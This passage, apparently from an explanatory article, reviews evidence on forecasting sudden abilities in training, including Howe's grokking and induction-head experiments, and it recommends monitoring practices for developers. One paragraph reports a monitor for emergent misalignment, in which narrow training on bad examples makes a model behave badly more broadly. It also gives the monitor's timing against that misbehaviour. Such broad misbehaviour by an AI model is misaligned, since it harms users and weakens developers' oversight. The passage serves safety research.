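The paper also fits a formula for the length of the warning, but the formula requires the grokking time, which is what a forecaster wants to know. For the slowest run on the command task, which grokked after about 115,000 steps, the formula gives a warning of about 140,000 steps, so the warning would have come before training began.

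### Testing warnings as forecasts

Howe set stricter rules. A forecaster could raise only one alarm per run, had to keep false alarms to 5% or less, and was scored on how early the alarm came. The negative cases included runs where the ability could never form.

The results were mixed across 466 grokking runs. For networks learning handwritten digits, a combination of several measures gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. It stopped working when Howe changed how the networks trained, because the change disrupted the measures that had kept false alarms low. On arithmetic, no forecaster stayed within the 5% limit. Some networks that never generalized showed more apparent progress than those that were about to.

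Howe had more success with induction. Thirty small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, acquired it between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's measure of the attention head that records the previous token crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the correlation between the two times was 0.977. Training loss predicted the order in which the runs acquired induction equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of warning.

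Howe then applied the forecasting rule to new runs without changing it. The predicted range, 300 steps wide, contained the step at which the ability appeared in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the signal and the ability, so adding a fixed number of steps to the time of the signal could not work in general. Multiplying the time of the signal by about 1.19 fit all these cases, and this rule also succeeded in all five runs at a new learning rate.

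The signal also gave false alarms in all ten runs in which induction could not form, using a language where recording the previous token is useful even without induction. Requiring early signs of the ability in the model's behavior too removed these false alarms.

This is the best evidence that internal measures can predict a sudden ability, though it comes from one researcher, one ability and very small models. The ability's appearance was not a case of grokking, since the training loss dropped at about the same time. Howe also had three advantages that developers of large models usually lack: a known precursor, dozens of similar runs for calibration, and runs in which the ability was impossible.

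### What monitoring does the evidence justify?

Finer tests are the easiest improvement. Developers can test a model often during training, let it attempt each task many times, give partial credit, and score the parts of a task separately. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, it learned each digit of the answer in its own sudden step, and one of these steps did not show up in the average loss because it overlapped with another.

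Fine-tuning a copy of the model on a dangerous task is another useful check. If a little training produces the ability, a poor score on the original test isn't very reassuring. This check doesn't require understanding the model's circuits, but it requires extra training and may miss abilities that nobody thought to test.

Internal measures are worth adding where researchers know which circuit an ability depends on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that circuits found in small models could guide measures for large ones. Induction is an example, since the same kind of attention head appears in both. Developers should test any alarm based on these measures on runs where the ability can't form, and test it again after changing the training method. An alarm is then a reason to test the model more closely, but the lack of one isn't evidence of safety, because many alarms have failed on new seeds or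 tasks.

A monitor can be useful even if it gives no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks models for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more generally. Among 24 runs in which both the alarm and the misbehavior crossed the danger threshold, the alarm came before the misbehavior in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. Developers could use the monitor to stop a run or return to an earlier checkpoint, but not to predict the problem.

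Neel Nanda drew a similar distinction on the podcast AXRP. He said that forecasting matters more for changing what AI developers do, while understanding matters more for working out what is going on inside a model. Grokking research has so far contributed much more to understanding than to forecasting. It justifies checking models for abilities that their test scores don't yet show, but not relying on any current measure to predict when those abilities will appear.
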